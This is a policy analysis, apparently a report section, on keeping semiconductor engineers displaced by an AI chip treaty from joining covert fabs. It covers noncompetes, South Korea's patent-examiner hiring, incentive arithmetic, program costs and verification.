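Intel's recent job cuts come closer to what a treaty would do. In August 2024, the company announced it would cut about 15,000 jobs, and in July 2025 it said it expected to end the year with about 75,000 employees in its core business. These totals don't show where people went. To find out, a researcher could follow former staff through payroll records or professional profiles, which would include technicians whom patent studies miss. But Intel's engineers were looking for work during the AI boom, so even if nearly all of them found ordinary jobs quickly, that would be a poor guide to how engineers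 would fare after a treaty.

### Legal barriers and their effects

Noncompete agreements can delay a move, especially when money depends on them. Liang took no official post at Samsung until TSMC had paid for his shares, about two years after he left TSMC. But if TSMC was right about his teaching, Samsung had his help much sooner. The court's ban came almost three years after he joined Samsung and seven months before Samsung's FinFET chips went into production. It named only Samsung, so it could not stop him from joining SMIC in 2017.

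How strongly a noncompete agreement binds an engineer depends on where the engineer lives. A South Korean court recently barred two former Samsung chip workers from working at SK Hynix for 18 months. California, where Nvidia and AMD have their headquarters, does not enforce most noncompetes. An agreement that bars an engineer from working for any competitor, including legitimate ones, may leave that person out of work just when a covert program is recruiting.

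Trade-secret law still applies after a noncompete expires, but the former employer has to find out about the leak. ASML says its staff remain bound by confidentiality after they leave, but European privacy law limits how far it can track them. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer whom it accused of stealing secrets. He declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with Chinese government support, according to court documents cited by Reuters. TSMC had more success when it sued SMIC in the United States in the 2000s. Chen wrote in 2015 that SMIC had posed no threat since then, but by 2022 it was shipping 7-nanometer chips.

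The law also protects some kinds of knowledge poorly. RIETI's *Growing Flow of Technology Drain*, a column from a Japanese research institute, notes that much of the technology people feared losing to South Korea could not be protected under Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act. An employer can more easily prove that a former employee took a file than that they used judgment acquired at their old job.

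South Korea found 23 cases of industrial technology leaking abroad in 2023, up from 14 in 2019, and those involving chips rose from 3 to 15 (The Korea Times, 2024). Cases outside the chip industry fell from 11 to 8. Better detection might explain some of the rise in chip cases, but the threat of prosecution had not stopped them.

The United States tried a broader restriction in October 2022. It barred American citizens and permanent residents from supporting, without a license, the development or production of advanced chips at fabs in China, even if they lived abroad and used no American technology. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American toolmakers withdrew people from the Chinese memory maker YMTC. The rule worked fast because large companies obeyed it and could order their employees to stop.

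The rule's long-term effect is less clear. Washington restricted chipmaking equipment at the same time, and Reuters' sources said that export controls as a whole had slowed China's progress, so it is hard to tell how much the loss of American staff contributed. SMIC still went on to develop N+3. The rule did not cover Dutch or Chinese engineers without American residence, and ASML employs many of them. An American who chose to break the rule could also hide behind a false name. Those who obeyed had to stop working at advanced Chinese fabs, and the rule did not offer them other jobs.

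## Designing an employment program for chip specialists

While the United States has restricted where chip engineers may work, South Korea has also tried hiring them. In 2023 its patent office, KIPO, began employing veteran chip engineers as examiners, who judge whether an invention deserves a patent. One aim was to keep foreign companies from recruiting them. These engineers had not lost their jobs because of a treaty, but the scheme is probably the closest existing model for a program that would redirect chip specialists.

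KIPO surveyed 30 of these examiners, and 22 said that before joining they had received job offers from foreign companies or had considered working abroad, according to Asia Economy's *Expansion of Hiring Private Retiree Patent Examiners... Support for Advanced Industries*. This evidence is limited because the survey combines people who had offers with people who had only considered moving, and the examiners were answering their new employer. Asia Economy's *"Judged as a Valuable Opportunity" Semiconductor Experts Start Second Careers* reported that about 90 percent of the first group of examiners still worked in the chip industry when KIPO chose them. KIPO's results are therefore a poor guide to how engineers would behave after a treaty put them out of work.

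### Whom to cover

A secret fab needs many different skills, and a program that covered only star researchers would leave most of the people with those skills available for hire. KIPO's first 30 posts illustrate the range. Six were for lithography and deposition (laying thin films of material on a wafer), six for etching, cleaning and substrates, and four for assembly, inspection and packaging, according to Jeong's *KIPO to Hire Retired Private Sector Experts as Patent Examiners*. The rest were for design, materials and displays.

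Scher and colleagues think only a few thousand researchers are crucial. If so, covering everyone who lost a job would waste a lot of money. A program could instead keep a core register of perhaps 3,000 people, chosen based on their past work, and give lighter help to the rest.

The core register should include recently retired engineers, because the Shenzhen project recruited them. It should also include the toolmakers' service staff, whom a covert fab could not openly hire. Core specialists who still have jobs should be able to join too, since recruiters also approach them.

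Companies' payroll and training records would show who qualifies, so the program would not have to rely, as the US Energy Department did, on people's descriptions of their own pasts. Officials should use records from before the governments announced the program. Otherwise a company could relabel its staff as AI chip specialists and have the public pay their wages. A government that planned to cheat might still leave its best people off the list of qualifying specialists. Toolmakers could help catch this by comparing the list with their records of the customers' engineers they trained.

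### What work to offer

A program could use five main instruments, and most engineers would need only one or two of them.

| Instrument | What the engineer gets | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | Pay for a piece of civilian research | Supports scientists whose institutes can't pay them | Often part-time, and tends to keep teams together |
| Wage insurance | Part of the pay lost by taking a lower-paid job | Cheap, and rewards a return to ordinary work | Gives nothing to people who find no job |
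| Paid noncompete | Money for staying away from some employers | Quick to start, and can cover retirees | Leaves the person's time free |
| Forfeitable pension | A sum paid years later to those who keep the rules | The engineer has more to lose each year | A government can replace what its own recruit loses |
| Inspection or verification job | A full-time salary | Colleagues notice an absence | Few posts, some with access to secrets |

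Project grants worked reasonably well for Soviet institutes, which had buildings and staff but no money. They suit chip engineers less well because a fab can't run on a small research grant, and a half-time grant would leave an engineer free to advise someone else for the rest of the week. Grants might still help university groups that lost funding because a treaty restricted their research.

Patent offices have real work for chip specialists. In the first half of 2023 KIPO processed 11,163 semiconductor cases, up from 9,676 a year earlier, though it had also put chip patents on a fast track and reorganized its staff. More recently, vacancies among South Korea's patent examiners rose about sevenfold in two years, and each examiner was handling more than 200 cases a year, as 김 reported in *[2026 국감] 특허심사관 결원 2년 새 7배 급증…1인당 연 200건 넘게 처리* (2026). Examiners read about new processes but never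 run them, so some of the practical skill a secret fab would want should fade. But they also see inventions before the public does, and a broad research ban would leave them fewer chip patents to examine.

There are also very few posts. The whole semiconductor bureau has 167 people, according to KIPO's *Annual Report 2023*. The first intake was well below what the office had planned, which disappointed the industry, according to Asia Economy's *Patent Examiners Severely Insufficient... Only 30 Hired Trapped in 'Small Government' Policy*. Asia Economy's *Patent Office Recruiting 39 'Semiconductor Veteran Retirees'* reported that a second round offered 39 posts.

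The treaty itself would also create jobs, since the MIRI draft calls for inspectors to follow AI chips from the fab to the data center. A former process engineer would be good at this, because he or she could spot machines that a plant making only phone chips wouldn't need. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. If a chip treaty covered 700 sites and kept two inspectors on duty around the clock at each, it would need roughly 7,000 people, since each post would take about five people to fill. Many would need to know data centers rather than fabs. Inspection could employ much of a core register, but not the tens of thousands of people a strict treaty might put out of work.

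A process engineer sent to inspect a rival's fab may also bring home the kind of knowledge the program is meant to contain. For short-notice inspections, the draft requires both the inspected government and the one that requested the inspection to approve the team, and permanent inspectors would need a similar rule. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) suggest neutral third-party authorities to verify how companies make chips. The paper is mainly about tampering, but such an authority could also employ engineers to check production, and its staff would have weaker ties to any one company.

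Other engineers could build the equipment that inspectors use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists unfinished hardware tasks that would suit chip specialists, including devices that intercept data passing between AI chips, sensors that measure a data center's power use, tamper-proof server enclosures, and a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design. These tasks need circuit designers more than etching specialists.

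Few such jobs exist yet. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya describes a field short of talent and money, and a Berkeley workshop on AI treaty verification that drew about 40 people. The organizers wanted specialists in analog circuits, silicon photonics and hardware security. In mainland China, a community working on treaty verification was "essentially nonexistent." A treaty that relied on these jobs would have to fund them in both China and the United States well before it put anyone out of work. It would also have to divide up the work, since an engineer who knew a whole monitoring system could tell a covert program how to defeat it.

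If redirected engineers took university posts instead, officials would have to decide which chip fabrication courses the engineers could teach, because the draft prohibits governments from assisting banned research, including through teaching.

### How much to pay

An illustrative calculation shows how hard it would be to outbid a determined state. Suppose the program pays a core engineer a premium of $60,000 a year above normal salary for five years. At an interest rate of 5 percent, those payments are worth about $260,000 at the start. Suppose also that officials catch half of those who defect to a covert program, and that anyone caught loses the whole premium. The expected loss from defecting is then $130,000. For that loss to match a $700,000 signing bonus like those in China's recruitment drive, the premium would have to be about $323,000 a year.

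The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the premium. A one-in-two chance might be realistic for someone who keeps the program job and secretly gives advice in the evenings, but an engineer who moves abroad can't keep coming to work and would almost certainly lose the premium. If that loss were certain, a premium of about $162,000 a year would match the $700,000 bonus. Attendance checks that exposed every defection would therefore deter as much as doubling the premium.

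The example leaves out some of the recruiter's advantages, such as the salary a covert program pays on top of a bonus. Reuters found that one Chinese optics institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates, plus personal subsidies of up to $140,000. A $60,000 premium could compete with the subsidy, but perhaps not with the salary.

It also leaves out most reasons for refusing. An engineer who defects may face prosecution, have to leave family behind, live under a false name and never work for a normal company again. Suppose one engineer would need $600,000 to make up for all this. The $700,000 bonus would then leave a gain of $100,000, and the engineer would go if there were no premium. The premium would change that decision, because the expected loss of $130,000 is larger than the gain. It has this effect only on people who would need between $570,000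 and $700,000, since those who need less would go anyway and those who need more would never have gone. Nobody knows how many engineers are in that range, so a program that falls far short of matching the bonus could still be worth having, or could be nearly useless.

Legal penalties can deter an engineer who stays at home or hopes to return, but they have much less effect on someone who has already moved to a state that protects its recruits, as ASML found when it sued a former engineer.

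A yearly premium also becomes a weaker incentive over time. At the start of the fourth year, the engineer has only two payments left to lose, worth about $112,000. If the program instead puts each $60,000 into a pension fund that pays nothing until the end of the fifth year, the engineer has about $301,000 to lose at the same point, at the same public cost. But an engineer with a mortgage may need the money now, and may not trust governments to pay in five years. Someone falsely accused could also lose a large sum, so an independent panel would have to hear appeals. Paying perhaps half the premium each year and holding back the other half seems sensible.

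Paid noncompetes could help in the first months, before the program has found people work. Because a contract can't name a secret fab as a forbidden employer, it would have to require engineers to disclose every employer and client and get approval for new ones. Approval should be easy to get for jobs at ordinary chip companies, since having a legitimate job makes a covert offer less attractive.

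Wage insurance would be enough for most people. If an engineer who earned $150,000 a year working on AI chips took a job on car chips at $110,000, insurance that covered half the difference would pay $20,000 a year. Governments could run the insurance through the tax system without knowing much about the engineer's skills. But the engineer would lose little if the payments stopped, so wage insurance suits the large group whose knowledge is useful but replaceable.

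### Who would pay, and how much it would cost

Public salaries give a low starting point for the cost of program jobs. In a recruitment notice, the Korea Invention Promotion Association (한국발명진흥회, 2026) offered intellectual-property specialists one-year contracts at about 66 million won a year before tax, or about $47,000 at an assumed 1,400 won to the dollar. These weren't chip jobs, and senior engineers at Nvidia or TSMC would probably expect several times as much. The table shows the yearly cost of each kind of support for a core register, a medium-sized program, and one large enough for almost everyone idled by a full halt to AI chip production. It leaves out offices, equipment and monitoring.

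| Support per person each year | 3,000 people | 20,000 people | 80,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance, $20,000 (assumed) | $60 million | $400 million | $1.6 billion |
| Public salary, $47,000 (Korean notice) | $141 million | $943 million | $3.8 billion |
| Premium only, $60,000 (assumed) | $180 million | $1.2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Public salary and premium, $107,000 | $321 million | $2.1 billion | $8.6 billion |
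| Premium that matches a $700,000 bonus, $323,000 | $970 million | $6.5 billion | $25.9 billion |

A program for 20,000 people could give the salary and premium to a core of 3,000 and wage insurance to the other 17,000, for about $660 million a year. If core salaries had to be $150,000 rather than $47,000, the total would rise to about $970 million. At the ISTC's cost of about $3,300 per person per year, covering all 20,000 would cost $66 million a year, but few chip engineers in rich countries would change their plans for $3,300 a year.

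Governments could fund the program with a levy on chip buyers. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000, or $31,000 each. If the treaty capped production at 5 million AI chips a year and prices stayed the same, sales would total about $156 billion. A 1 percent levy would raise nearly $1.6 billion, more than twice what the mixed program would need at Korean public salaries. A full halt in production would end this revenue just when the program had the most people to support. Governments could prepare by building up a reserve while production continued.

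The treaty body should hold the premium and pension fund, while governments or employers pay ordinary salaries. If an engineer's own government paid the premium, it could keep paying it after moving the engineer to a secret fab.

### Confirming that people are doing the work

The ISTC had to rely on timesheets and occasional visits to judge whether research was genuine. Work in ordinary full-time jobs is easier to verify, since a patent office knows how many cases an examiner has decided and an inspection team knows who came to work. For people on wage insurance, payroll and tax records show an employer and a salary. Officials would still have to check that the employer was a real business, because a covert program could set up a front company and report its wages correctly.

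Participants could also agree to share their travel records, since such records helped TSMC build its case against Liang Mong-song. Checks under a contract are easier to defend than the compulsory monitoring in the MIRI draft, because the engineer chooses to accept them in return for money. But those who most want to avoid the checks won't sign, so a refusal by someone on the core register would be worth a polite inquiry.

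Interviews require few resources but are easy to undermine. The draft has the United States and China interview researchers and lets the home state oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. Engineers whose government had ordered them to work in a secret fab would be unlikely to admit it in front of one of its officials. Baker and colleagues also caution that the effectiveness of interviews depends on how well people can lie, and that of whistleblower programs on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.

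The program might do more good by encouraging people to report offers than by persuading them to refuse. Suppose a covert program has to approach 50 engineers to fill its posts, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting the approach to the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 92 percent. The real chance would be lower, because recruiters pick people they expect to keep quiet. Still, a small reward and a phone number that engineers trust could cost much less than a premium. South Korea already pays rewards for reporting industrial spies, according to Dong-Ilbo's *지식재산처 1주년, 기술유출 막고 K브랜드 지켰다* (2026). The MIRI draft would go further by voiding secrecy agreements that block such reports and offering asylum to those who make them.

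### When to stop

In a normal market, an engineer's knowledge loses value as competitors adopt newer processes, so delaying the engineer's move to a competitor by a year or two can be useful. But if a treaty banned research to improve chip fabrication, an engineer who left the industry in the treaty's first year would still know something close to the best process five years later. Practical skill would fade without use, though the rest of their knowledge would go out of date slowly. Governments should therefore expect to pay specialists for longer under a research ban than under a production cap.

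A five-year term for each person is a reasonable start, with extensions only for named specialists whose knowledge is still rare. Payments could shrink over the last two years so that nobody suddenly loses their income on a date a recruiter could plan around. The fund could hold back part of each pension for two more years to give people a reason to keep reporting their jobs after the salary ended. If governments raised the cap on AI chips before the terms ended, companies would rehire many of these people and the program could release them.

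The core register needs to stay closed to new groups. KIPO's scheme began with chips, and within a year it was seeking 38 examiners for batteries. It later planned to hire another 60 in biotechnology, robotics and artificial intelligence, according to Asia Economy's *KIPO to Hire 60 Patent Examiners in Bio, Robotics, and Artificial Intelligence*. That may be good policy for a patent office, which needs examiners in every field, but a security program that grew the same way would soon be paying people nobody had worried about, as IPP did.

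### How the program would affect each route

The program is most likely to succeed at preventing emigration. An engineer who moves abroad has to give up the job, the premium and the pension, and colleagues will notice within days. The program's pay can't match the highest bonuses, but it can help people who would rather stay and need a decent income. It would do little to keep someone as ambitious as Liang.

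Advice sold from home is harder to prevent. A full-time job leaves evenings and weekends free, and a video call with a foreign fab doesn't show up in attendance records. The pension and the reporting rewards matter more here, and so do the police, because the engineer is still in their jurisdiction. South Korea's technology police opened criminal cases against 334 people in a year, Dong-A Ilbo reported, though that figure isn't limited to chips. The force has since added 34 officers and three investigative units, according to Herald Business' *South Korea's IP office launches expanded special judicial police unit*. A government could hire many more investigators than that for the price of 3,000 premiums, and that might be a better use of the money against home-based advising.

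The program cannot stop a government from assigning its own engineers to a secret fab. The government can order them to go, replace any pension they lose, and tell the treaty body that they have retired. Verified jobs would only make their absence easier to notice. If a government secretly took 100 of 2,000 registered engineers and inspectors then visited 60 of the 2,000 at random, the inspectors would have about a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one who was missing. Some of the 60 would be ill or on vacation on any given day, so the inspectors would have to give each absent person a week or two to meet them before drawing any conclusions.

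A careful government would avoid the register. It could use engineers it had never listed, borrow staff from a permitted phone-chip fab, or train new graduates, as the Shenzhen project did. Evidence of missing engineers also might not lead to an inspection. Under the MIRI draft, a short-notice inspection requires the consensus of the executive council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own secret fab.

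Paying a fab's engineers to stay together would make it easier for a covert program to recruit the whole team. The employment program should instead pay individuals rather than companies, and place colleagues from the same process team with different employers. The drawback is that people who have moved once for work may be more willing to move again, including abroad.

The importance of splitting up chip production teams depends on the treaty. If companies may still make AI chips under monitoring or a cap, the teams will stay together, and scattering the few people who lose their jobs will do little to lengthen the time a breakout would take. After a full halt, a subsidy that kept teams together would do real harm, because they would otherwise drift apart. Even then, many team members could legally keep working together on phone chips, and no employment program could prevent that.

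### Is it worth paying for?

Other chip work might absorb most of the people a treaty put out of work, especially under a mild cap, which is a good reason to keep the program small and rely on wage insurance. The program would still need a core register, because a covert program would look for a few people with rare skills, including some who were retired or unhappy in their current jobs.

Payment could also reward threats. If an engineer who mentions a foreign offer gets a larger premium, others will soon seek or invent such offers. The sixteen South African specialists who threatened to reveal secrets at least had a real grievance over their severance pay. A program can reduce the problem by publishing rates based on past work and never negotiating them individually. Rewards for reporting a recruiter should depend on evidence that the approach was real. Companies might also lay off engineers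 they would otherwise have kept, knowing that the public would pay for them. Making each company cover part of the cost for its own former staff would discourage this.

Scher and colleagues suggest that monitoring chip companies may cost less than monitoring people, and simple arithmetic supports this. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock at each of 50 plants would take about 500 people, or $75 million a year at an assumed $150,000 each, while premiums for a core register of 3,000 would cost $180 million. Monitoring companies would also guard against more kinds of cheating, since a secret fab needs machines, parts and chemicals as well as engineers. If governments could afford only one of the two, they should probably monitor the companies.

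But company monitoring misses activity outside those companies. According to Reuters, international banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment, and auctions in China were selling older ASML lithography machines as recently as October 2025. A project that bought such machines and hired retired engineers to run them might have little contact with any company under inspection. A core register would fill part of that gap. It would help least where inspectors already tracked secondhand equipment well.

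Rich states don't need foreign subsidies to support their engineers, which is the biggest difference from Russia in 1992. South Korea pays its retired chip experts from its own budget to protect its industry. The United States, Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands could do the same, and so could China, although it might prefer to use the engineers itself. Outside money would matter mainly in poorer states that did some of the packaging or testing.

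But the ISTC's grants also gave foreign auditors access to Russian institutes, which let them in because they needed the money. A government that can pay its own engineers has no such reason to open its records, so treaty parties would have to write access into the text. They could require each government to support its core specialists to an agreed standard, share the register with the treaty body, and let foreign inspectors meet the people on it without an official in the room. If a government refused these private meetings, the treaty would lack the one check that might reveal that government's own secret fab.
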